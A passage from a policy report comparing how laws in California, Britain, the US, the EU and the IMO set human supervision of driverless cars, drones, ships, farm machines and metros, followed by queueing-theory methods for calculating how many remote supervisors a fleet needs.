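California regulates the remote operations centre in more detail than the other jurisdictions described here, but it also leaves the ratio to the company. It came closer to setting one in 2024, when the DMV proposed in an early draft that companies work out and report the maximum number of vehicles each remote driver or assistant could safely monitor, as Lockridge reported at the time.

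For remote assistants, the text adopted in April 2026 instead requires the company to describe how it assigns requests and how it decides "how many agents are required to be available" at a given time. This suits a company whose agents work from a shared pool, because it can explain its method without having to claim that each agent looks after a fixed set of cars. But a regulator loses a simple figure to check against the staff rota.

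The adopted rules do set a time limit for answering the emergency services. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies it to commercial Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to certify that:

- remote staff will pick up calls to a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, at any hour when a vehicle is on a public road;
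- a police officer or firefighter standing near the vehicle can reach remote staff through its two-way voice link within 30 seconds;
- the staff can immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

Whoever answers must have "situational awareness of the autonomous vehicle" and be able to act on it, so a call centre that only takes messages would not qualify. Heavy trucks have no two-way voice requirement in this list, but the plan their operators must prepare for emergency services includes the same 30-second telephone line.

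The limit matters most to small operators. An operator with ten cars needs somebody free to answer within 30 seconds at every hour it operates, just as one with a thousand does. Without a big team to share that duty, it may have to pay a person who spends most of the night waiting.

The rule is also narrower than its summary suggests. The 30-second limit applies to responses to emergency officials, not to requests for help from a robotaxi or its passengers. For the car's requests, the company describes its response times in its safety case. A company could therefore answer the fire service within 30 seconds and still leave a car blocking a lane for several minutes while the car waits for advice.

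San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, asked the DMV to collect monthly figures on how many emergency calls companies connected within 30 seconds, one minute or two minutes, or later. The agency noted that neither the amended draft nor the DMV's explanation of it mentioned collecting this data regularly. A company's certificate shows that it has a system for answering in time, but only call records would show how well that system works when many cars stop at once.

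The two-minute rule concerns geofencing, which means marking out an area on a digital map. During a building fire, for example, a local emergency official can send companies a message defining an area that their vehicles must avoid. Each company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area or keep out, though the cars may take longer to leave. Software could handle the message without a human, so the rule need not change how many people are on duty. It may still create work for them, because a car inside the area could request help if fire engines block its way out.

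A remote assistant must also have a valid driver's licence and general training, and the company may give them only the types of request it has trained and certified them to handle. An agent certified to advise on blocked lanes but not on crashes cannot take a crash call, even if no one else is free. Fifteen people on duty may therefore include some who cannot answer a particular car's request, so a ratio calculated from the whole team may overstate the supervision available.

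California demands much more of remote drivers than of remote assistants. Remote drivers need an individual permit from the DMV, three years of continuous licensing and a largely clean driving record. The company must also explain how it will reduce the risk that tired remote drivers make mistakes, which the section on remote assistants does not require. The DMV had proposed permits for assistants too, but says it dropped them because the vehicle keeps control of the driving while an assistant gives guidance, and because permits would be a burden in a job that people may enter and leave frequently. The first reason follows from the legal definition of driving. The second is a little uncomfortable for the companies, since frequent turnover would also mean that more of the people answering requests are new to the work.

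Another proposal would have affected staffing more directly by requiring all remote assistants to work inside California. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' trade group, objected that this draft requirement had no apparent safety benefit. The qualifications for assistants in the adopted text do not include the requirement, which would have prevented Waymo from using its agents in the Philippines, Arizona or Michigan to assist cars in San Francisco.

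Distance between a vehicle and its remote assistant adds to latency, so the DMV requires companies to disclose the delay. The safety case for driverless testing or commercial service must give the average and maximum delay and describe how the company tested that its operations can handle it. The company must also continuously monitor the state of the vehicle and its communication link, but software can do this, so the rule does not require a human to watch each car's video feed.

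The public may see little of these descriptions, because state law protects trade secrets and other confidential business information. Waymo already treats its ratios as trade secrets and could do the same with its description of how it sets staffing.

If a company supervises its cars badly, the DMV can restrict that company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather without setting a ratio for everyone. For example, halving the fleet of an operator with 600 cars in service and 15 assistants would lower its ratio from 40:1 to 20:1 if it kept the same staff. Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Understaffing is difficult to see from the street, so neither power guarantees that anyone will identify it as the cause of a problem.

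### A licence: Britain's no-user-in-charge operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle on journeys with no "user-in-charge", meaning nobody in the vehicle who can take over the driving. The operator must also deal with problems such as a breakdown or an obstruction. A legally separate "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for the way the vehicle drives. One company can hold both roles.

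The Act contains no oversight ratio. To get a licence, an operator must be of good repute, have sound finances and be able to do the job competently. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. The government could use those regulations to set a maximum number of vehicles per person, or it could assess each company's staffing plan when the company applies for a licence. Either approach would allow different ratios for a slow shuttle on a fixed route and a robotaxi in central London. If an operator falls short, the authorities can act against its licence, which puts the whole business at risk and not only the job of the person on duty.

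A robotaxi service also needs permission to carry paying passengers. Existing British law on taxis, private hire cars and buses assumes a human driver, so the Act creates a passenger permit that exempts a service from parts of that law. A permit can last up to five years and may carry conditions. The local taxi licensing authority must consent if the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, and the government must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities before granting a permit. Local bodies can use these steps to ask how many people will watch the fleet, though no statute specifies an acceptable number.

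In June 2025 the government announced that it would bring forward passenger permits so that small commercial pilots without a safety driver could start in spring 2026. It planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, pilots in late 2026 depend on permits and their conditions, and the operator licence meant to govern supervision in the long run is not yet in place.

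### The federal position in the United States

American federal law sets no oversight ratio for automated road vehicles and has no licence for remote assistants. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates vehicle safety, investigates defects and can order recalls. The states decide who may drive and, mostly, whether a driverless service may operate. Markey has asked the agency to investigate the companies' remote operations, and it could investigate a series of crashes that involved bad remote advice, but it has no staffing rule to enforce.

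Because of this division, a remote assistant in Arizona may advise a car in California and, minutes later, one in Texas under different state rules. The company can either train all its assistants to the strictest standard or keep track of which assistants are allowed to advise which cars. Training everyone costs more, but it keeps more assistants available for each car.

Federal rules limit the working hours of commercial truck drivers. California applies those limits to people who drive heavy trucks remotely, but its section on remote assistants contains no equivalent. Federal law generally lets the driver of a goods vehicle drive for up to 11 hours after ten hours off duty, so Aurora's 12-hour shifts might need to change if a regulator decided that its assistants counted as drivers.

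## What supervision do the rules require for drones, ships and working machines?

Away from public roads, supervision rules differ widely. US law requires a separate pilot for each small drone, and California requires an operator at the controls of every moving farm machine. Driverless metro lines have run since the 1980s with control-room staff watching the whole line. The first international code for autonomous ships sets no ratio, but it requires a remote centre to have separate documents for each ship it operates.

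### Drones: one pilot, one aircraft

Part 107 of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations covers drones under 55 pounds. The FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions* explain that Section 107.35 allows a pilot to operate only one at a time.

Under the full wording of section 107.35, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, nobody may "manipulate flight controls" for two drones at once. Nor may anyone act for two at once as the remote pilot in command, who is responsible for the flight, or as a visual observer, who helps to keep watch. An operator therefore can't raise the ratio by letting software fly ten drones while one pilot is responsible for all of them. By contrast, Waymo can share its agents among many cars partly because the law does not treat those agents as drivers.

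The limit on observers can force a company to use more than one person per drone. A company that flies four drones at once, each with a pilot and an observer, needs eight people.

Section 107.31 also requires unaided visual contact with the drone at all times, which is hard to maintain when several drones are in different parts of the sky. A company that wants one person to supervise several drones beyond the horizon needs relief from both sections.

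That relief usually comes as a waiver. FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* lists flying several small drones with one pilot among the operations that require a waiver, and the applicant has to explain how the flights will stay safe. A waiver covers only the operation it describes, and each company has to apply for its own. FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2024) for COLSA, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, lets a pilot or observer handle more than one drone at a time, but only under the certificate's provisions.

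Some waivers are broader. In 2019 AiRXOS, then part of GE Aviation, obtained one covering any type of small drone at any Part 107 location in the country, provided the aircraft and site met an FAA-approved checklist. Earlier waivers had limited the operator to one type of aircraft in one place, according to AviTrader's *AiRXOS receives nationwide approval for multiple unmanned aircraft operations* (2019).

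Drone light shows probably have the highest ratios, since they fly hundreds of aircraft without a pilot for each. Pilot Institute's *Sample Part 107.35 Drone Waiver* (2020), from a company that trains drone pilots, uses them to introduce the waiver process. A show can reach 100:1 or more because its designers fix every path in advance and the organisers can keep the audience from standing underneath. The pilot supervises one formation and can end the whole show with one command. Supervising a hundred delivery drones flying to a hundred addresses would be much harder, so a light-show ratio is weak evidence of what the FAA would accept for deliveries. The large delivery companies also mostly work under air-carrier certificates and individual exemptions instead of Part 107.

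In August 2025, the FAA proposed a more general rule, Part 108, which would make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine, without a waiver for each operator. Instead of a pilot for each aircraft, a company would have an operations supervisor, responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who may each oversee more than one drone. Under the simpler of the proposal's two kinds of approval, fleets would be limited to 100 active drones for package delivery and 25 for aerial surveying.

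A fleet limit doesn't determine how many drones each person supervises. Under the limit of 100, a delivery company could have 100 drones in the air with five coordinators on duty, a ratio of 20:1, or with only two, a ratio of 50:1.

Part 108 was still not final on 3 December 2026. It had been under White House review since 10 July, and the statutory deadline was 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). An executive order had set an earlier target of 1 February. Pete Meachum, the Transportation Department's chief of staff, blamed part of the delay on a wish to avoid writing particular technologies into the rule, and indicated that the final text would be close to what the public had already seen (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). Until the rule takes effect, the default remains one pilot per small drone, and a pilot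 needs individual permission to fly more than one at once.

The European Union's drone rules sort flights by risk. Simple, low-risk flights within the pilot's sight need no prior permission. An operator who wants one pilot to handle several drones normally has to apply to the national aviation authority for an authorisation in the "specific" category, and submit an assessment of the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. American operators apply for an exception to a ban instead, but under both systems the number of drones per pilot is recorded in a document written for that operation.

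### Ships: one master at a time, but how many ships?

A conventional cargo ship may have a crew of about twenty, so shipping starts with many people per machine. The legal difficulty is that maritime law makes one of them, the master, responsible for the ship and assumes the master is on board.

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. It covers both cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions and the remote operations centres that run them. The master may now work from such a centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible for the ship at any time.

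That provision limits how many masters a ship can have, but nothing in the Code's 24 chapters limits how many ships a master can command, so one person could in principle command several at once. British guidance for smaller craft has the same gap. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* allows only one master at a time for each remotely operated unmanned vessel, but it doesn't limit how many vessels that master can command.

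The Code controls sharing through paperwork for each ship. A remote centre should hold a separate certificate and safe manning document for every ship it operates. The manning document lists the people needed to run that ship. If the centre operates several ships, it should also have a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, approved by every flag state that issued one of the manning documents. A centre with six ships under three flags would need six certificates, six manning documents and one plan approved by all three flag states. A regulator would see from the plan whether the same person appears in all six manning documents.

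Adding a ship can lead to a review of a control centre's approval. In the Code's example, a centre's operators are approved to control one ship. If a second is added, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the first approval. Under a similar rule, WeRide would have had to seek approval again as it moved from 10:1 to 40:1.

Several operating provisions also make a high ratio difficult:

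- If anybody is on board, the master should be on board too. A ship that carries even two maintenance workers therefore can't share its master with other ships.
- The master has to approve the voyage plan and any change to it, and should receive the ship's alerts at all times.
- Remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" the autonomous functions. Waymo's agents have no such duty.
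- In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to control the ship until the emergency is over.

The emergency provision affects staffing most. Suppose a centre runs twelve crewless ships with three masters on duty, a ratio of 4:1. If one ship catches fire, its master has to concentrate on it, and the other two must take over that master's remaining three ships, which leaves them with five or six each. The handover can't be instant, because the Code also calls for an incoming master to have enough time and resources to understand a ship's situation before accepting command. A cautious centre would keep a fourth master in reserve, which would bring the normal ratio down to 3:1.

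The rules clearly provide for people supervising several ships. Workstations that show alerts from more than one ship should sort them by ship and let an operator pass a ship's alerts to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm, which is sensible because a failed satellite link could leave a whole fleet needing help at once.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as voluntary guidance that governments can try out. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. It also reports that few crewless or remotely operated commercial ships exist yet. Individual flag states will probably be the first to decide how many ships one master may command.

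### Working machines in Europe: a supervisor who looks in occasionally

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. It introduces the category of "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines whose essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. A driverless forklift or self-driving excavator would qualify. Farm tractors, road vehicles, seagoing ships, aircraft and trains mostly fall under other laws.

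The regulation defines the supervisor as the person responsible for supervising such a machine. The supervisor works through a supervisory function, which it describes as "remote non permanent surveillance": a device that receives information and alerts from the machine and can send it a few orders. Where a machine needs this function, the design must meet several conditions:

1. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The function allows nothing else, so the supervisor can't use it to drive the machine around the site.
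2. The supervisor can give these orders only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and while its protective devices are working.
3. The machine alerts the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need a human.
4. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine can't operate.

A supervisor may therefore look away, but the supervisory link must stay on while the machine is running. This requirement doesn't set a ratio of supervisors to machines, so one person could supervise thirty forklifts in a warehouse if alerts were rare enough.

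The second condition matters when one failure stops many machines at once. If a power cut stops all thirty forklifts and the supervisor needs a minute to check the area around each one before restarting it, the last will stand idle for half an hour. In a warehouse the loss is almost entirely financial, so the owner can reasonably decide how many supervisors to pay for.

Read literally, the second condition applies to stopping as well as starting, so a supervisor whose camera fails might be unable to stop the machine remotely. The regulation can allow this because preventing accidents does not depend on the supervisor. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has given it an order. It must also work inside an enclosed and protected zone, or detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed.

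The regulation governs what manufacturers may sell and contains little about how many people a warehouse has to employ. Member states may add rules to protect workers who use machines, as long as the rules don't require changes to the machines that conflict with the regulation. So a country could set a minimum number of supervisors under its workplace safety law.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

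The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 approaches supervision from the software side. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
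- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The measures have to match the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting where it works. The article sets no general ratio. Its only staffing number applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

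Article 14 could still limit a ratio indirectly. Oversight is hard to call effective if one person covers so many machines that alerts routinely go unanswered. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manufacturer could also state a maximum number of machines per supervisor in its instructions. A factory that exceeded that number would have to explain why after an accident, even though the Act itself sets no maximum.

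Under the Act as adopted, these requirements apply to machinery only if the AI is a safety component of the machine, or the machine itself, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, aircraft, ships' equipment or trains, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for those products.

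Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the rules for AI in regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. The same package of amendments may also change how far the Act applies directly to machinery. On either timetable, no machine had to comply with Article 14 in late 2026.

### California's farm machines: one operator, on board

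Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety code requires all self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" when it is moving under its own power.

An existing exception lets the operator stand elsewhere on the machine, but it helps very little with autonomy. The Mendocino Voice reports that the operator must see the machine's path and anybody near it, stay within 10 feet of the controls and be able to reach them easily, and that the machine may not exceed 2 mph. Pulling an implement 10 feet wide at that speed, a tractor covers about 2.4 acres an hour, against 6 acres at 5 mph. The ratio is still 1:1, because the operator must ride on the machine.

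The rule predates the technology. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, traces the first version to about 1960, when it covered tractors. A 1976 amendment provided for driving controls in another location, and the current opening sentence dates from 1977.

Manufacturers have tried to change the rule. The state rejected a petition from the Association of Equipment Manufacturers in 2019. Monarch Tractor, which makes electric tractors that can run without a driver, later asked for permission to operate them with nobody on board under safety conditions. It lost by four votes to three, according to The Robot Report. As of September 2026, the rule still had no exception for fully autonomous machines.

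Tim Bucher, who runs the farm software company Agtonomy, contrasts California with the rest of the country. "In every other state, we operate freely," he says in Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*. Bucher has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the practical difference is large. A vineyard elsewhere might have one worker supervise four small tractors. In California the same vineyard would need four operators, so autonomy would save no driving labour.

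### Trains: a control room for the whole line

Fully driverless metros are the oldest large-scale example of shared supervision. Lille opened one in 1983, and Paris has run Line 14 without drivers since 1998. Railway engineers call this Grade of Automation 4, which means the system starts and stops the trains, works the doors and deals with many failures without needing staff on board.

Automatic protection equipment, rather than the control room, keeps the trains apart. It tracks each train and prevents it from entering a stretch of line that another one occupies. Platform screen doors keep passengers off the track on many lines, and elsewhere sensors can stop the service if somebody gets onto the track. The controllers adjust the timetable, talk to passengers, watch the power supply and decide how to recover from a breakdown. Other staff travel round the system and can board a stranded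 train to drive it by hand.

Operators therefore tend to divide the work by task. One controller may handle train movements and another the power or the stations. A line with 30 trains and three controllers on duty has a ratio of 10:1. Ten more trains at rush hour would raise it to about 13:1 without giving the power controller much more to do. A minimum number of controllers per train would suit such a line badly. Safety approval instead depends on whether the whole system, including staff and emergency procedures, can take over what the driver used to do.

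### Why the starting points differ

Much of the variation in required supervision comes from differences in who can get in the machine's way, whether it can stop safely, and how long a human has to react.

| Machine | Who may be in the way | If it stops | Where the rules start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | Other aircraft, people below | It may hover or land, but falls if it loses power | 1:1 |
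| Cargo ship | Other ships | It drifts, which is dangerous near a coast | One master for each ship at a time; sharing needs approval |
| Driverless metro | Almost nobody on the track | It stands on a protected track | A control room for each line |
| Mine truck | Workers with permission to enter | It stands on a closed road | The safety plan for the site |
| California tractor | Farm workers | It stands in a field | 1:1 |

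A drone fares badly on all three. People live underneath it, and other aircraft share its airspace. If it loses power at 400 feet, the normal height limit under Part 107, it reaches the ground in about five seconds, ignoring air resistance. A drone at the normal speed limit of 100 mph and a light aircraft flying towards it at 120 mph would close the last kilometre in about ten seconds. When the FAA wrote Part 107 in 2016, it relied on a person watching the drone to prevent such a collision, and a person who has to watch one aircraft continuously can't safely watch five. The FAA also carried over aviation's existing idea of a pilot in command, one identifiable person responsible for each flight.

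Railways separated these jobs long before they removed the driver. A train often can't stop within the distance its driver can see, so nineteenth-century railways had signallers keep trains apart, and each signaller already dealt with many trains. Automation took over the driver's remaining work on lines that mostly kept the public out and protected a stopped train from the one behind.

Open-pit mines got much the same protection by controlling the site. A mining company can close the roads its driverless trucks use, fit other vehicles with tracking equipment and train everyone who enters. A truck that meets something unexpected can stop and wait without ordinary traffic coming up behind it, so a controller who takes three minutes to respond mainly delays the ore.

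Ships fall somewhere in between. Two vessels six nautical miles apart and heading towards each other, each travelling at 15 knots, have twelve minutes before they meet, which is enough time for a supervisor to turn from one screen to another. But autonomous ships share the sea with other vessels, and the Code gives them no privilege over conventional ships. In a crowded strait, a supervisor may have only two minutes, and stopping may put the ship in the path of others. A master might reasonably supervise several ships in mid-ocean but only one on the approach to Rotterdam, and a single fixed ratio would not allow for that.

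California's rule for tractors doesn't fit the pattern. It requires someone on board, even though a vineyard is private land and the tractor is slow and can usually stop where it is without danger. On these three conditions, a vineyard looks more like a mine than an airport. There is reason for caution, because workers may be on foot between the rows and a farm can't keep people away from its machines during harvest as easily as a mine can. But the requirement dates from a time when a moving tractor without an operator was out of control.

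## How is the number of supervisors calculated?

Most of these rules leave the number of supervisors to the operator. Operators can estimate how many machines one person can handle, as robotics researchers do, from how long a machine runs before it needs a human and how long the human then takes to help. Staffing a team that shares a group of machines requires a different formula, developed for telephone exchanges.

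### Fan-out: one person, many machines

Fan-out is the largest number of machines one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on a robot's "neglect tolerance", which is how long its user can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. In plain terms:

fan-out = (time alone + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

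Suppose a robotaxi drives itself for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help. Its fan-out is (59 + 1) ÷ 1 = 60, so one person could look after 60 such cars if they needed help one at a time. A remotely driven car needs a person the whole time, so its fan-out is 1.

Doubling the time alone to 118 minutes would raise the fan-out to 119, and so would halving the interaction time to 30 seconds. A clearer screen for the assistant can therefore help as much as better driving software. But improving one time can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that its user ends up with less free time than before.

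Fan-out can also rise without increasing the work done per supervisor. The simplest robot in their paper travels in a straight line until it meets an obstacle, and slowing it down lengthens the time before it needs help. A robotaxi at half speed might likewise send half as many requests per hour, but it would complete fewer trips. The company would need fewer agents per car, but its miles per agent-hour would stay about the same.

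Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking, and an observer with a stopwatch can't tell whether an assistant is studying a junction or daydreaming. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure the fan-out and how long a robot stays active, then use the equation to calculate the interaction effort.

The time a robot is left alone is no simpler, since it depends partly on the user. People who don't trust a robot step in before it needs them. The dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) attributes the overly optimistic predictions of older fan-out models to this mixing of robot capability and human behaviour.

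### Adding the time a machine spends waiting

Real machines don't get stuck in turn. Two may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one of them has a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both delays to the formula:

fan-out = time alone ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robotaxi above waits a minute on average before anyone attends to it, its fan-out falls from 60 to 59 ÷ 2 + 1 = 30.5.

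Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with a simulator in which one operator supervised four military drones. The drones followed planned routes to their targets. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and sometimes armed and fired the weapons. Including the waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, which would reduce a prediction of twelve drones to four. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even with a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent.

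These percentages apply best to remote monitoring, because a robotaxi that requests help avoids much of the delay. The formula also underestimates how many cars one assistant can handle when requests queue, because it counts a minute of waiting as a minute of work, even though an assistant who keeps one car waiting is usually busy helping another. Cummings and Mitchell intended the formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

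### Treating the fleet as a call centre

Waymo's agents take requests from a common pool, so what the company needs to know is how many people will keep waits short across the whole fleet. A call centre has the same problem. Its planners start with the offered load, the average number of people that the requests keep busy:

offered load = requests per minute × minutes per request

If 30 vehicles each request help once an hour, they send an average of 0.5 requests per minute. If each request takes a minute to answer, the offered load is 0.5, which means an average of 0.5 people are busy at any time. For 3,000 such vehicles, the offered load is 50.

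The team has to be larger than the offered load because requests arrive irregularly. If exactly 50 people handled a load of 50, every busy spell would leave a backlog that they had no spare capacity to clear, and the queue would grow without limit over time.

The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how much larger the team should be for the Copenhagen telephone exchange, and published the result in 1917. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies his formula, now called Erlang C, to remote operators. It gives the chance that a request finds everybody busy. For an offered load A and a team of N people, that chance is

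C = T ÷ (S + T)

where

- S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!
- T = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. A standard extension gives the chance of waiting longer than a time t, when the average answer takes a time h:

chance of waiting longer than t = C × e^(−(N − A) × t/h)

Here e is about 2.718. The further the team exceeds the offered load, the faster long waits disappear.

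### The same cars at 10:1 and 53:1

Suppose the company wants fewer than 1 per cent of the cars' requests to wait over 30 seconds.

For the 30-vehicle fleet, A is 0.5. With three people, S = 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 1.625 and T = (0.125/6) × 3/2.5 = 0.025. The chance of any wait is T ÷ (S + T) = 0.025 ÷ 1.65, or 1.5 per cent. Multiplying this by e^(−2.5 × 0.5) (about 0.29) gives a 0.4 per cent chance of waiting over 30 seconds. With two people, that chance would be 4.7 per cent, so the fleet needs three, a ratio of 10:1.

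The same calculation for 3,000 vehicles gives 57 people, or 53:1. With 56 people, 1.5 per cent of requests would wait too long, and with 57 the share falls to 0.7 per cent.

| Vehicles | Offered load | People needed | Ratio | Share of time busy | People if requests double | Ratio if requests double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 3 | 10:1 | 17% | 4 | 7.5:1 |
| 300 | 5 | 10 | 30:1 | 50% | 15 | 20:1 |
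| 3,000 | 50 | 57 | 53:1 | 88% | 108 | 28:1 |

The cars in all three fleets are identical, and the ratio rises more than fivefold only because a larger team can share the work. In the team of 57, everybody is busy when about a quarter of requests arrive, but somebody becomes free roughly every second, so the waits are short. In the team of three, all three are seldom busy when a request arrives, but when they are, the average wait for one of them to finish is about 20 seconds.

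A company can therefore improve its ratio just by growing. WeRide credits its software for the rise from 10:1 to 40:1, but if its fleet grew over the same period, pooling could explain part of the rise. The ratio for these cars cannot exceed the fan-out of 60, however large the fleet, so a company already at 53:1 has little to gain from growing further.

Splitting a team increases the number of people needed. If the 3,000 cars belonged to a hundred separate fleets of 30, each with its own staff, they would need 300 people instead of 57. Rules that stop an assistant in one place from helping a car in another have a similar effect, as does certifying each assistant for only some types of request.

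If the request rate doubles, the small fleet needs only one more person because it already had spare capacity. The large fleet needs 51 more, and its ratio falls by nearly half. A large operator's staffing therefore depends heavily on the request rate, which the companies declined to give Senator Markey.

Answering faster takes few extra people. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) reports that Cruise answered 98 per cent of its remote assistance sessions within three seconds. To match that, the 3,000-vehicle fleet would need 64 people, seven more than for the 30-second target. The small fleet's three people could already meet the three-second target.

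### Requests that arrive together

Erlang C works only if requests are independent, meaning that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. Requests aren't independent when, for example, two robotaxis are stuck behind the same delivery van.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies a design in which one car creates a batch of tasks at once. When the car detects uncertainty ahead, software simulates many ways the scene could develop and sends each version to a person, so the car has a response ready for whichever version happens. Larger batches cover more possibilities, or let several people check the same one, but they require more people at the same time.

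The paper gives a formula that shows why batches of requests are hard to staff for. With an offered load of 50, as before, and requests arriving one at a time, the number of people needed at any moment varies around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7. If requests instead arrive in batches of ten, a tenth as often, the average is still 50 but the standard deviation is about 17. A team of 64 is two standard deviations above the average in the first case but would often be too small in the second, where the same margin requires about 83 people.

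Doubling the batch size doubles the staff needed, but doubling the number of batches per hour less than doubles it. The paper's example of driverless taxis in New York assumes that each taxi drives 70,000 miles a year and needs help every 5,205 miles, and that each task takes a minute on average. A fleet of 1,000 taxis would need help only once or twice an hour. But if tasks came in batches of around 500, keeping the chance that everyone is busy to at most one in a thousand could still take up to 1,000 people, as many as putting a safety driver in every taxi. With batches of 100, it would take at most 200 people, a ratio of five taxis to one person.

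Larger areas need fewer supervisors per mile driven. Daw and colleagues also used national survey data on miles driven to estimate the staff needed if every vehicle in the ten largest American metropolitan areas were driverless. People in Los Angeles drive about 2.1 times as many miles as those in Minneapolis, but the area would need only 1.8 times as many supervisors at the busiest hour. In the New York area, where residents own 9.3 million vehicles, about 2,850 supervisors could start on every task immediately with batches of 100.

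That last result looks far too good, probably because of the request rate. Daw and colleagues took the rate from the companies' 2018 reports to California on "disengagements", when a test car dropped out of automated driving or its safety driver took over. Cruise reported one every 5,205 miles. By 2023, its driverless cars needed remote assistance every four to five miles, more than a thousand times as often. Some of those sessions may have been trivial, and few would have needed a large batch of answers, but the disengagement rate is still a poor estimate of how often cars request help.

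Goodall's estimate for the whole United States has the same weakness. It uses Waymo's 2018 rate of one disengagement per 397 hours and allows five minutes for each. At those rates, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all American driving. About 12 million vehicles are on the road at any moment, or roughly 600 for every operator employed. Disengagements would keep only about 2,400 operators busy on average, so most of the 19,072 are presumably needed to cover shifts and busy hours.

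### Requests that cannot wait

A car about to join a motorway can't wait 30 seconds for advice, unlike a car stopped behind a van. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) examines a system in which a remote human takes control of an automated car for a risky merge. A merge counts as risky if the car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within a few seconds, even at full acceleration. If every supervisor is busy, the car merges unsupervised.

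Because nobody waits, the paper uses another of Erlang's formulas, usually called Erlang B. It gives the share of requests that find all N people busy and go unanswered:

share unanswered = (Aᴺ/N!) ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ/N!)

Under the formula, the earlier fleets need more supervisors to answer requests more reliably. If no more than 1 per cent of requests may go unanswered, the fleet of 3,000 vehicles needs 64 people and the fleet of 30 needs four. If the limit is one in a million, they need 87 and seven, which lowers the ratios of vehicles to people to about 34:1 and 4:1. This ten-thousandfold improvement takes about a third more staff in the large fleet and three-quarters more in the small one.

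The unanswered share measures how often a merging car has no human back-up, not how many people get hurt. The test for risk is cautious, and the car may merge safely by itself.

The 2021 study shows that cars can reduce the need for supervisors by helping one another. In its central example, 10,000 vehicles enter a road network each hour, and each supervised merge takes 30 seconds on average. When 30 per cent of vehicles are automated and those already on the road make room for merging ones, the supervisors cover 99.9999 per cent of the risky merges. Without that cooperation, the same team covers just over 90 per cent. As the share of automated cars grows, each supervisor can cover more of them, because more cars can make room. This is a mathematical result for an idealised ring road, and it depends on cars from different companies sharing their plans.

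Hickert and colleagues also make a rough estimate without any of these improvements. A 15-mile motorway trip at 50 mph lasts 18 minutes. If it includes one merge that takes a supervisor a minute, one person could cover 18 cars. Only about a third of American driving is on such roads, so the estimate rises to about 52 cars across all roads, although the paper gives 66 elsewhere. Both figures assume that each merge begins just as the last one ends. If cars cannot wait for help, a single supervisor with that workload would miss about half the merges, so the estimate makes sense only for a large team, and even then only as an upper limit.

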